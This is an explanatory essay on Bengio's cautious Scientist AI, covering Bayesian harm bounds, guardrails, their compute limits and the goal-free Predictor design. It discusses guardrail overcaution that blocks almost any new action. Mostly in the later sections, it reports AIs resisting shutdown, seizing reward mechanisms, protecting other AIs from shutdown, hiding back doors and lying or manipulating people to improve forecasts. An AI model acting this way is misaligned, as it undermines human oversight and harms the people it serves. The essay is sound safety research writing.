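# Bengio's cautious Scientist AI and safety bounds that tighten with more compute

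## The 2024 proposal: test each action against every plausible explanation

A cautious Scientist AI is an artificial intelligence that keeps track of many possible explanations of its data and rejects any action that would do serious harm according to even one plausible explanation. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, published the idea on 26 February 2024 in the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He had first described an "AI scientist" that proposes theories about the world and leaves action to people in *AI Scientists*, in May 2023. Bengio won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in 2018. In a May 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host introduced him as the most cited computer scientist of all time and as scientific director of LawZero, a research organisation.

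The 2024 post begins by asking whether enough computing power could, in principle, give us a provably safe AI of human level or above. Bengio describes an ideal calculation that would make actions safe, then asks how neural networks could approximate it. The approximation must be "convergent", as the title puts it, meaning that its estimate of risk should approach an exact upper bound as computing power grows. A developer who spends more on computation would then get a stronger assurance of safety.

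### Why one good explanation is not enough

The ideal calculation is Bayesian inference, a method for dividing belief among competing hypotheses. A hypothesis, written h, is here a candidate explanation of the data that also predicts what actions would lead to. Before anyone looks at the data D, each h has a prior probability P(h). The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability that h gives to the data that in fact turned up. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all hypotheses add up to one, gives the posterior probability:

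P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

If two hypotheses start out equally probable and one makes the observed data four times as likely as the other does, their updated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Common machine learning methods do not divide belief this way. Maximum likelihood training adjusts a network to make the data as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. Any single explanation that fits will satisfy either objective, so Bengio argues that training will tend to settle on one and ignore the others. More data may not help, because records of two quantities that rise and fall together can fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well, however long the records run. Telling the two apart requires deliberately changing A and watching B, and for much of the world nobody can run that experiment.

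In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, a talk given two months before the post, Bengio (2023) uses a toy case to show the danger of acting on a single theory. A robot stands before two doors, and two theories fit its data equally well. Under one, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, the cake is on the left and nothing much happens on the right. A robot that settles on one theory has a 50% chance of choosing the one with cake on the left. It then goes left, and half of those times the theory is wrong, so the overall chance of deaths is 25%. A robot that keeps both theories goes right, because nobody dies there under either.

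This argument is about confident error and would apply just as well to a system that only answered questions. It does not depend on Bengio's separate case against building AIs that pursue goals.

### From hypotheses to a rule for rejecting actions

Bengio represents hypotheses as computer programs, since a program can express any computable function, and sets no limit on their size. The prior favours short programs: P(h) is proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of the description in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis 20 bits longer than another starts about a million times less probable. If the longer one gives each observation twice the probability that the shorter one does, 20 observations make up the difference. As data accumulate, the set of hypotheses that still fit generally shrinks exponentially, and Bengio calls those with high posterior probability plausible.

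The proposal makes a substantial assumption that the correct hypothesis, h*, is among the plausible ones, though Bengio writes that this must be so by definition. The true explanation needs a prior above zero (a condition statisticians call realizability) and enough data to outweigh simpler explanations that are wrong. Bengio relies on the preference for short descriptions to give h* a nonzero prior, assuming that h* has a reasonable, finite length. He also assumes that the data are genuine and not consistently erroneous.

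Harm needs a definition too. Bengio would have people state the forbidden harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or by adopting a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He prefers this to having people label examples of harm, because a network could fit the labels too closely and go wrong elsewhere. The AI would infer what the words could mean from the whole record of human culture. Several readings will remain plausible, and the AI should take them all into account. Bengio later put this more formally in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, where the AI would learn to turn statements in ordinary language into random variables and calculate their probabilities. This assumes that someone can find out what each explanation h predicts about harm, which critics consider the hard part and call eliciting latent knowledge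 (ELK).

With these pieces in place the rule is short. In context c, reject action a if there is any h for which

P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The quantity on the left is a joint probability, the posterior of h times the probability of harm under h. A check of this kind, run before an action, is a guardrail. If the true explanation h* is plausible and predicts harm, then at least one plausible explanation predicts harm. The guardrail therefore allows an action if a search establishes that no plausible explanation predicts harm.

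The test then depends on the search, which could be done by sampling. A network would be trained to draw hypotheses from P(h | harm, a, c, D), which amounts to supposing that the action led to harm and looking for what would best explain it. Bengio compares this to the way a person hesitates when a worst case comes to mind. If many draws produce no hypothesis above the threshold, we can be more confident that none exists.

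The other way, which Bengio says would be even better, is to prove that no such h exists. He credits this approach to his collaborator David Dalrymple, who was then directing a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only if it comes with a proof certificate, a mathematical argument that a simple and trusted program can check. One kind is a branch-and-bound certificate. The prover splits the space of possibilities into regions and calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm in each. It discards every region whose limit is below the threshold, without examining the possibilities inside one by one, and keeps splitting the rest until no region is left. Dalrymple's sample specification requires a probability below one in ten thousand that someone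 comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing, so doing nothing can never count as harm. Bengio's rule also tests only proposed actions, and commenters on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, objected that people can also die because of inaction and that such a strict rule might leave the AI unable to act.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, ranks verification methods from 0 to 10. Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever is at level 6. The paper reserves the term "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where one knows after a finite run how much remains unexamined, so the sampling route falls short. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. Even a proof covers only the hypotheses and the definition of harm that went into it.

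The proof route has also changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for the proof workflow because he expected general models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme's second thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million moved from that plan to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

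### A worked example

Suppose a water utility asks such an AI whether to clean a city's pipes with a new chemical, and defines harm as someone dying. Three hypotheses about the chemical fit the trial results so far.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks down harmlessly | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It leaves an irritant | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
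| It dissolves lead from old pipes | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

There are several ways to turn these figures into one score for the action. The right-hand column below shows how each score changes if the lead hypothesis drops out and the other two posteriors rise to sum to 1.

| Score | All three hypotheses | Lead hypothesis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm according to the most probable hypothesis | 0.001 | 0.001 |
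| Average, weighted by the posterior | 0.020 | 0.0017 |
| Largest joint probability (Bengio's rule) | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| Harm according to the most cautious hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.01, a system that relies on its single best explanation approves the chemical and understates the average risk about twentyfold. The average and the largest joint probability both lead to rejection. The most cautious hypothesis does too, but it would give the same 0.9 even if the posterior of the lead hypothesis were one in a billion, so it is useful only with a plausibility cut-off.

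The average and the joint probability can also diverge. If the lead hypothesis is split into ten versions that differ only in which district has the worst pipes, each with a posterior of 0.002, then each version has a joint probability of 0.0018. None exceeds the threshold, so Bengio's rule allows the chemical, although the average is still 0.020. This matters because Bengio expects that exponentially many hypotheses may fit the data. Posteriors add up to one, so fewer than a hundred hypotheses can have a joint probability above 0.01, and if belief is spread thinly enough, none will. To make the rule workable, its users have to choose the threshold with this in mind or group hypotheses that agree on what matters. In the later post, Bengio proposes working with partial explanations, chiefly because complete theories are too large to calculate with.

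Averaging can also fail, as Bengio noted in the 2023 talk. If only the correct theory predicts catastrophe, the many theories that disagree can outweigh it. If the lead hypothesis had a posterior of 0.002 and no sister versions, the average would have been about 0.0035 and the chemical would have passed. Bengio suggested searching for the most alarming theory among those with high probability, an idea that he and his colleagues turned into formal harm bounds later in 2024.

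In this example, the targeted search finds the lead hypothesis far more often. The hypothesis comes up in 2% of draws from the ordinary posterior but in 91% of draws that assume harm has occurred, because it accounts for 0.018 of the 0.0197 total probability of harm.

### Training a network to do the sum

Nobody can write out a table like this for all computer programs. The traditional substitute, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves through the space of hypotheses in small random steps and spends more time where the posterior is high. It can take impractically long to get from one cluster of good hypotheses, or mode, to a distant one. Bengio instead proposes amortized inference. Developers train a neural network once, using a lot of compute, and it can then quickly give approximate answers to probability questions.

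His group's main tool for this is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object such as a causal diagram piece by piece. As Bengio explained in the talk, training rests on a single equation. Let q(h) be the probability with which the network generates h, and let Z be a number that it learns alongside. Training pushes towards

q(h) × Z = P(h) × P(D | h)

for every h, by penalising the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The right-hand side is computable for any given h, even though the sum over all of them is not. If the equation holds everywhere, q must be the exact posterior, since the values of q add up to one and Z can then only be the missing sum. The claim that more computation buys more safety comes from here: larger networks and longer training drive the error down, and at zero error the answer is exact. A second network can learn in the same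 way to give the posterior average directly, without listing hypotheses.

The network can do better than MCMC only if good explanations of the world form patterns, as Bengio conceded in the talk. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives the example of three known modes at three corners of a grid. A network that has learned the arrangement can guess that there is a fourth at the remaining corner, while a random walk would have to find it by chance. A listener from MIT also doubted the approach because the real world may pose inference problems that the network was not trained on. Bengio replied that handling new cases is ordinary generalization, which large models already do well. That expectation is reasonable but unproven, and in 2023 his group had only tried the method on problems that he called fairly small-scale.

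### When the network misses an explanation

A trained network will make mistakes, and Bengio sorts them by how dangerous they are. He worries little about inaccurate probabilities, where the network has the right hypotheses but slightly wrong numbers, because one can estimate the size of the inaccuracies from training errors and widen the safety margin to match. Spurious modes are bad hypotheses that the network treats as plausible. They make the AI reject some harmless actions, but h* is still among the hypotheses it considers, and comparing the network's own hypotheses with the data tends to remove the bad ones. The serious danger is a missing mode, a plausible hypothesis to which the network gives almost no probability. The right-hand column of the table above shows the effect. The chemical passes on the average and on Bengio's rule, and even the most cautious remaining hypothesis only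 just reaches the threshold.

Sampling from the network does not reveal the gap. Suppose the lead hypothesis never came up in training, so the network generates only the other two, with probabilities 0.918 and 0.082, and has learned a Z that is 2% too small. The training equation still holds exactly for both of these hypotheses. The error measured on the network's own samples is therefore zero, even though they omit the only explanation that predicts mass poisoning.

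One remedy is to train on hypotheses from another source. The equation has to hold for every h, so developers can use any source that can eventually produce every hypothesis, including a second network that explores more widely. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, describes such a system. A "Teacher" network learns to propose objects on which the "Student" network has a large error, with extra weight on those that the Student generates too rarely. The paper tests this on artificial grids where walls of low reward surround the high-reward cells and decoys lie in between. On a two-dimensional grid with 676 high-reward cells, a Student trained only on its own samples found about 645, and one trained with a Teacher found them all. The largest grid had four dimensions and about a million cells, of which 1,296 were high-reward according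 to the paper's formula. The Student alone found about 17 of these, and with a Teacher it found about 247.

That is nearly a fifteenfold improvement, but it still leaves about four fifths of the modes undiscovered in a toy world where the modes lie in a regular pattern. The space of explanations of the real world is far larger, and nobody has a formula for the number of modes in it.

Bengio's next remedy is to use more computation when the AI makes a decision. The AI could keep training or sampling on the action in question, much as the Go program AlphaGo refines its initial evaluation of a position by searching through continuations. This helps correct inaccurate probabilities, but it helps with missing modes only if the extra sampling is exploratory. A network that gives the lead hypothesis a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of producing it in a million draws.

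The remaining remedy is to include hypotheses from people. Bengio wants the AI to express its hypotheses in a form that translates into natural language and back with little loss, so that humans can inspect them and add their own theories. The prior helps because the AI can describe a published theory very briefly by citing it. Given a specific hypothesis h, a developer can calculate the right-hand side of the training equation and check whether the network has underrated h. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar test for learned world models, which checks that they assign enough credence to models scientists have built. The AI would discard human theories that contradict the data and keep the rest, so in Bengio's words "we could have missing modes, but only for theories that humans also miss".

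This seems to be the most practical part of the proposal, because it replaces an endless search with a long but finite list. It only works if somebody has written the theory down, the translation preserves it, and the network can work out what it implies for an action that its author never considered. For example, a chemist may have published the reaction between the chemical and lead without thinking about drinking water.

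Bengio also notes in the post that a hypothesis missing from the check is missing from the planning too, because the AI would use the same posterior, in the same network, to choose actions and to check them. This is partly reassuring. An AI whose posterior lacks the hypothesis that the chemical dissolves lead cannot deliberately poison a city that way, and a planner cannot get a harmful plan past the guardrail by using knowledge that the guardrail lacks.

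But the AI can cause harm without planning to. The utility wants clean pipes, the planner proposes the chemical because it cleans well, the check finds nothing wrong, and if the lead hypothesis is true, there is a 90% chance that people die. The shared network makes this sort of accident harder to catch. A planner that accounted for the lead would have avoided the chemical even if the guardrail had failed, and a guardrail with separate knowledge might have stopped a planner that didn't. Because both use one network, a single omission disables both protections and makes the dangerous option look better than it is when the AI compares it with the alternatives. Bengio had acknowledged this risk in the 2023 talk, where he offered a guarantee that the AI would do no worse than any human. An action that passed the check could still be very dangerous, but no human would have foreseen the danger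 either.

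## What the harm bounds prove, and whether more compute tightens them

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about searching for the most alarming plausible hypothesis. They start with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority can overrule the one who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not equally credible, so the paper uses their posterior probabilities to decide which ones to include.

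The theorems in *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?* assume a Bayesian oracle, which gives the exact posterior of every hypothesis and the probability of harm under each. Bengio and colleagues published the paper in 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A co-author introduced it in a forum post of the same name, agreeing that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and describing the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs", which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

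### When observations are independent

The easier theorem concerns independent, identically distributed data, where every observation comes from the same source and none affects the next, as with repeated throws of one die. Suppose h* is on a possibly infinite list of hypotheses, its prior is above zero, and no two hypotheses on the list make the same predictions. A theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949 then implies that the posterior of h* tends to one as data accumulate, so h* eventually becomes and remains the most probable hypothesis.

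Proposition 3.3 follows in two steps. Write harm(h) for the probability of harm that h gives to an action, and let h′ be the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Then

P(h* | D) × harm(h′) ≥ P(h′ | D) × harm(h′) ≥ P(h* | D) × harm(h*)

After enough data, the true hypothesis h* has the highest posterior, so P(h* | D) harm(h′) ≥ P(h′ | D) harm(h′). The right-hand side is at least P(h* | D) harm(h*), because h′ is the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Dividing by P(h* | D) gives harm(h′) ≥ harm(h*), so the harm probability under h′ is an upper bound on the true one.

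This differs slightly from Bengio's February rule, which compared the product itself with a threshold. In the water example, the lead hypothesis has the largest product, 0.018, and the bound is its harm probability, 0.9. The change helps when belief is split among versions of a hypothesis. If the lead hypothesis comes in ten versions, each has a product of 0.0018, which is still larger than the harmless hypothesis's 0.0009, so the bound stays at 0.9. With thirty versions, each product is only 0.0006, so the harmless hypothesis has the largest product and the bound falls to 0.001.

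The theorem allows this because it applies only once h* has become the most probable hypothesis. By then, a system that relied on its most probable hypothesis alone would get the probability of harm exactly right. Caution is useful before that point, when the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also does not give the number of observations needed to reach that point, which can be very large if other hypotheses make nearly the same predictions as h*.

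Realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis has a nonzero prior, is just as important. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it fails. A coin is fair, but the AI considers only two hypotheses, say that it lands heads with probability 0.7 or with probability 0.3. Whenever heads lead tails by ten, the exact posterior favours 0.7 by about 4,800 to one, and the odds are reversed whenever tails lead by ten. In an endless series of tosses both leads occur infinitely often, so the AI keeps switching between near-certainty in each of the two false hypotheses. It already calculates the posterior exactly, so a faster computer wouldn't help, and neither would more tosses.

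If no hypothesis on the list is exactly right, probability concentrates on those that best predict the data. But a hypothesis can predict the recorded data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a harm that hardly ever appears in them.

### When each observation can affect the next

An AI's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent. Propositions 4.2 to 4.5 drop the independence assumption, and they also hold from the first observation onwards. The argument tracks W = 1/P(h* | D), which grows as the true hypothesis h* becomes less probable given the data D.

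When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/P(z | h*), where m(z) is the average probability that the hypotheses gave to z, weighted by their posteriors. Since h* is true, z turns up with probability P(z | h*). The expected multiplier is

sum over z of P(z | h*) × m(z)/P(z | h*) = sum over z of m(z) ≤ 1

so W does not rise in expectation. Suppose h* gives heads a probability of 0.5, its only rival gives 0.9, and each has a posterior of 0.5. W is then 2. Heads would raise it to 2.8 and tails would lower it to 1.2, and because the coin really is fair, the average is still 2.

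Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price that does not rise in expectation. If the share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times today's price, an investor could buy it, sell at that point and make money on average, which is impossible for such a share. More precisely, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ (Ville's inequality, 1939). W starts at 1/P(h*), so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of h* never falls below δ × P(h*), however long the AI runs (Proposition 4.2).

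Proposition 4.3 turns the floor into a bound on harm. With the same probability, at every time and for every action,

harm(h*) ≤ the largest value over all h of P(h | D) × harm(h) / (δ × P(h*))

because the value for h* alone is already at least harm(h*). This supplies the threshold that Bengio's February rule left open. Suppose the water utility wants to be 95% sure that the true probability of harm is at most 0.01, and the truth has a prior of 1/1000. It must then reject any action for which some hypothesis has a joint probability above 0.0000005. For the new chemical, the largest joint probability of 0.018 gives a bound of 360, which is useless for a probability. Even without the lead hypothesis the bound would be 18.

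Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 improve the bound by limiting the committee to credible members. With the hypotheses ranked from most to least probable, a hypothesis is credible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. The credible set is finite, and it contains every hypothesis with a posterior of α or more, because the running total never exceeds one. If α is below δ × P(h*), then h* stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability in the set is then an upper bound on the true one.

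Bengio and colleagues show that the lower bound on the posterior probability of the true hypothesis, h*, cannot be raised in general. In their example, h* has only one rival. The first observation has probability δ under h* and is certain under the rival, and the two hypotheses agree on everything afterwards. If δ = 0.05, there is a 5% chance that this observation occurs and shifts the odds twentyfold towards the rival, and no later observation will shift them back.

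Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the user has to choose α without knowing the true hypothesis's prior. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 1/1000, α must be below 0.00005, and up to 20,000 hypotheses could each have a posterior that high. With a prior of 2^(−100), α must be below about 4 × 10^(−32), and up to about 2.5 × 10^31 hypotheses could qualify. Under Bengio's preference for short programs, even a hypothesis of about 100 bits, or a dozen characters of text, has a prior that small. The guardrail has to find the most alarming hypothesis in this set for each action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior.

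### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a small simulated gambling machine. It has ten arms, each with a random selection from ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden, randomly chosen list, and each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers put the limit at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They meant this to resemble cases where profit conflicts with safety.

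The agent, which favours arms with high expected reward, plays for up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a rejection threshold, and the episode ends if all arms are blocked. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, varying the threshold and, for Proposition 4.5, α.

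| Guardrail | Its estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true hypothesis | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over all hypotheses | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | Probability under the hypothesis with the largest joint probability | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
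| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Highest probability in a large set | Rejects almost everything: few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Highest probability in a smaller set | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Highest probability in a very small set | Rarely rejects anything: frequent deaths |

A threshold of 0.1 was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because 25 steps with a 10% risk each end in an explosion 93% of the time. A guardrail that checks actions one at a time needs a threshold based on how many actions there will be.

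The theorem also guarantees nothing at the useful settings of α. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is below zero once α exceeds about 0.001. In a separate run in which the agent chose arms at random and nothing exploded, the bound at larger values of α held far more often than the theorem required, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

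The experiment is a fair test of the decision rules because neither a bad approximation nor a missing hypothesis can explain the deaths. In this setting, the worst-case rule had no clear advantage over a simple average. Because approximation error played no part, the experiment provides no evidence that a neural network would approximate the posterior closely enough. The researchers also did not vary computing power.

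*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which presents the Scientist AI programme, returns to estimating an average, the expected probability of harm over all plausible interpretations of a safety rule. The system can still reject an action when only some interpretations predict harm. But the average is not an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

### Paralysis, and harm from doing nothing

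The 2024 paper lists overcaution as its first open problem. Some simple theories that fit any amount of data may predict harm from harmless actions. For example, adding the clause "but the next new chemical that anyone uses will kill people" to h* gives a hypothesis that fits all past observations as well as h* does, so the data cannot count against it until somebody uses a new chemical. If the clause adds 20 bits, the new hypothesis has a posterior about a millionth of that of h*. With α at 4 × 10^(−32) and a posterior near one for h*, the credible set includes every such variant with a clause of up to about 104 bits, so the guardrail would reject almost anything new.

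Critics of the February post had a similar worry about the hypothesis that harm follows whenever humans would not understand what is going on. They worried that this hypothesis is simple enough to keep a noticeable posterior probability, and that it would block much of the work people might want an advanced AI to do.

The rule also ignores harm from inaction, such as deaths from bacteria that the chemical would have killed in the pipes. Comparing the world with and without the action would help. But if the AI does nothing whenever it is unsure which is worse, it will still hold back in cases where acting is clearly better on average.

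The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it. They note that this assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Defenders reply that an indecisive AI could still be useful. It would be unsuitable for emergencies, such as a fire on an aeroplane, but it could invent technology and help design a better second generation. This is convincing for research, where a delay usually does little harm, but less so if AI already runs many things that people depend on. Another weakness is that the operators of an AI that does nothing would be tempted to lower its caution setting until it became useful. Under Proposition 4.5, that could mean raising α, and the guarantee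 lapses once α reaches δ × P(h*). The operators would not notice the lapse, because P(h*) is unknown.

The 2024 paper suggests a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a remedy. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent built around this idea. The agent maximises expected reward, but gives control to a trusted mentor, human or AI, when the reward it expects falls too low. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent's prior allows for rewards down to −L, a large negative number. An agent used to high rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new and could lose a lot. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent gives enough weight to hypotheses in which everything now goes wrong that its expected reward drops and the mentor takes over. In this design, the alarmist hypotheses that would stop a guardrail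 from allowing any action instead lead the agent to get help. The mentor has to know a safe action, but does not have to recognise every catastrophe.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, while mentors act an ever smaller share of the time. They also prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent acting on its own will never be the first to trigger an event that a program of K bits can recognise.

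The required L again grows exponentially with the event's size in bits. Ignoring the constant, protection against a 20-bit event takes an L of about a million, and protection against a 100-bit event takes about 10^30. The proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also blocks some new but harmless results, including some that would take more skill than the mentors have. The proofs still assume the true environment is in the prior, and no computer could run the agent exactly.

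### What more compute can tighten

In August 2024 Bengio wrote that a neural network's estimates can converge to the true posteriors with "only" unlimited compute, without unlimited data. More compute brings the network closer to the posterior but doesn't narrow the posterior itself, as more data does.

In the water example, the exact posterior of the lead hypothesis is 0.02. A poorly trained network might give it 0.0001, and more training could correct that. But no amount of training will then move it to 0 or 1, because that requires testing the chemical on lead pipes.

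More compute can also make an action look riskier. When the network finds the missing lead hypothesis, the average probability of harm rises from 0.0017 to 0.020. This improves the estimate but doesn't tighten it in the usual sense of lowering an upper bound.

Developers can lower an upper bound if they know how wrong the network might be. Suppose they know that its estimate of the average is within 0.05 of the exact figure. An estimate of 0.02 then means the average is at most 0.07. If further training cuts the margin of error to 0.005, the same estimate means the average is at most 0.025. The error is hard to know, however, because a network can fit its own samples perfectly and still miss a mode. The 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for approximation error and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

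In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use safety margins of this kind, but they assume that the network converges to the posterior, in the sense that the share of queries with a large error goes to zero. A network with finite training may therefore still be overconfident on rare queries. They add that the error rate need not fall steadily, and they leave measuring uncertainty from limited compute to future work. Rare errors matter more when an agent searches for actions that will pass, because the search favours actions whose risk the network underestimates.

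The effect of an error also depends on how the guardrail combines the hypotheses. Suppose a network drops hypotheses whose posteriors add up to one in a million and is otherwise exact. The average probability of harm changes by at most about one in a million, but the maximum over the credible set could fall from 0.9 to 0.001, because a single hypothesis can determine the maximum. With α at 4 × 10^(−32), the network would have to be right about hypotheses that are too improbable to appear in any feasible number of ordinary samples. More compute is therefore likely to make the average reliable long before it makes the worst-case bound reliable.

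Bengio's claim that more compute tightens the bounds holds in a limited sense. If the data, the prior and the definition of harm stay fixed, more compute can bring the estimated bound closer to the bound given by the exact posterior. The gap between the exact posterior's bound and the true probability of harm depends on the data, and the proof that it is a bound requires the true hypothesis, h*, to have a prior probability above zero.

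The 2026 paper still requires realizability. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. They do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Their safety theorem also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute, and the poisoned water supply would be such a mistake.

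## From the cautious AI to Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

The AI in Bengio's 2024 post would choose actions and check them against its own posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he and twelve co-authors published in February 2025, instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains its data and gives probabilities for answers but doesn't choose actions or pursue goals. The design keeps the posterior over explanations, the preference for short ones, the neural network that approximates the calculation, and the guardrail. The 2026 paper on the Predictor adds a way to separate what people say from what is true, and a theorem about what training is likely to produce.

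### The case against agents

In the 2025 paper, an agent has three properties: intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits its data has no preference, but it would have one if its developers counted errors on one class double. Bengio and his co-authors think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only way of acting would be to report probabilities.

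Their case against agents starts from self-preservation. An AI can do little towards any goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Current training could supply such goals in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and a sufficiently capable system could collect the most reward by seizing the mechanism that issues it and keeping people away. Training on human text could also pass on human drives. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio cites models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a means to reward but easy to explain as imitation of people. A model that resists shutdown causes the same trouble even if, as sceptics may argue, it is only playing a role.

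More compute makes an agent better at carrying out dangerous plans, whereas Bengio wants it to make Scientist AI safer.

### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts, which do the jobs of the two networks in the earlier proposal. The world model generates explanations, and the inference machine estimates the probability of an answer averaged over those explanations. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions.

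The world model is separate from the inference machine because describing how the world works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo could practise on games generated from those rules, and the world model could likewise generate practice questions for the inference machine. Only compute would then limit the inference machine's training, although real data would still limit what the world model can learn. When the paper came out, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

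The paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. In research, it would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories. For the water utility, that might mean soaking a piece of lead pipe in the new chemical. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm from another AI's proposed actions. It could also help people find out whether a superintelligent agent can be made safe. An untrusted agent given that job might hide a back door in the design.

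### Recording who said what

A network that learns to continue human text learns what people would say, including their mistakes, flattery and lies. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training data first, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act" of the form "source S asserted X", with a date and place, which is true even when X is false. "X is true" becomes a hidden variable whose probability the AI has to infer.

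Suppose the manufacturer of the new chemical states that it is safe in lead pipes. To use invented numbers, the AI initially assigns this claim a probability of 0.5, and estimates that the manufacturer would make it with probability 0.99 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. The manufacturer's statement then raises the probability only to about 0.52. If an independent laboratory reports the same, and would do so with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, the probability rises to about 0.95.

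The Predictor, a neural network, supplies such probabilities. It takes a statement and a context, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and estimates the posterior probability of the statement. It can answer at once or use the Explainer, another trained model, which proposes hidden statements that may be relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates the probability of those statements, and the system averages its answer over several sets of them. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. If the steps are sound, the Predictor can assign the conjecture a higher probability.

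Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hidden statements. This gives the Predictor practice in judging facts even in fields such as psychology, where most of the data are things people have said. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to appear in the best explanations because one fact can explain many separate claims. For example, if the chemical dissolves lead, that explains a plumber's complaint, a journal article and a product recall.

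They also assume that the network will interpret "X is true" as intended in fields where its training data include few verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts mainly teach the model how to express claims about reality, and that training would not work without them. The host, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether lessons from theorems and programs would carry over to psychology. Bengio replied that if they didn't, the model would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, as it should when it is uncertain.

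That would be the safer way to fail. The model might instead interpret "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X" and answer confidently. This is a version of the ELK problem, which Bengio and colleagues say they solve only in part. They suggest testing for it by asking the model about the same claim in both forms, but report no tests. They also list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm for it.

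### Training that ignores consequences

If developers reward an AI for accurate forecasts, it can earn more reward by changing the future. Bengio's examples in the interview are an AI that lies to obtain more computing power and one that gets people to kill each other because an empty world is easier to predict.

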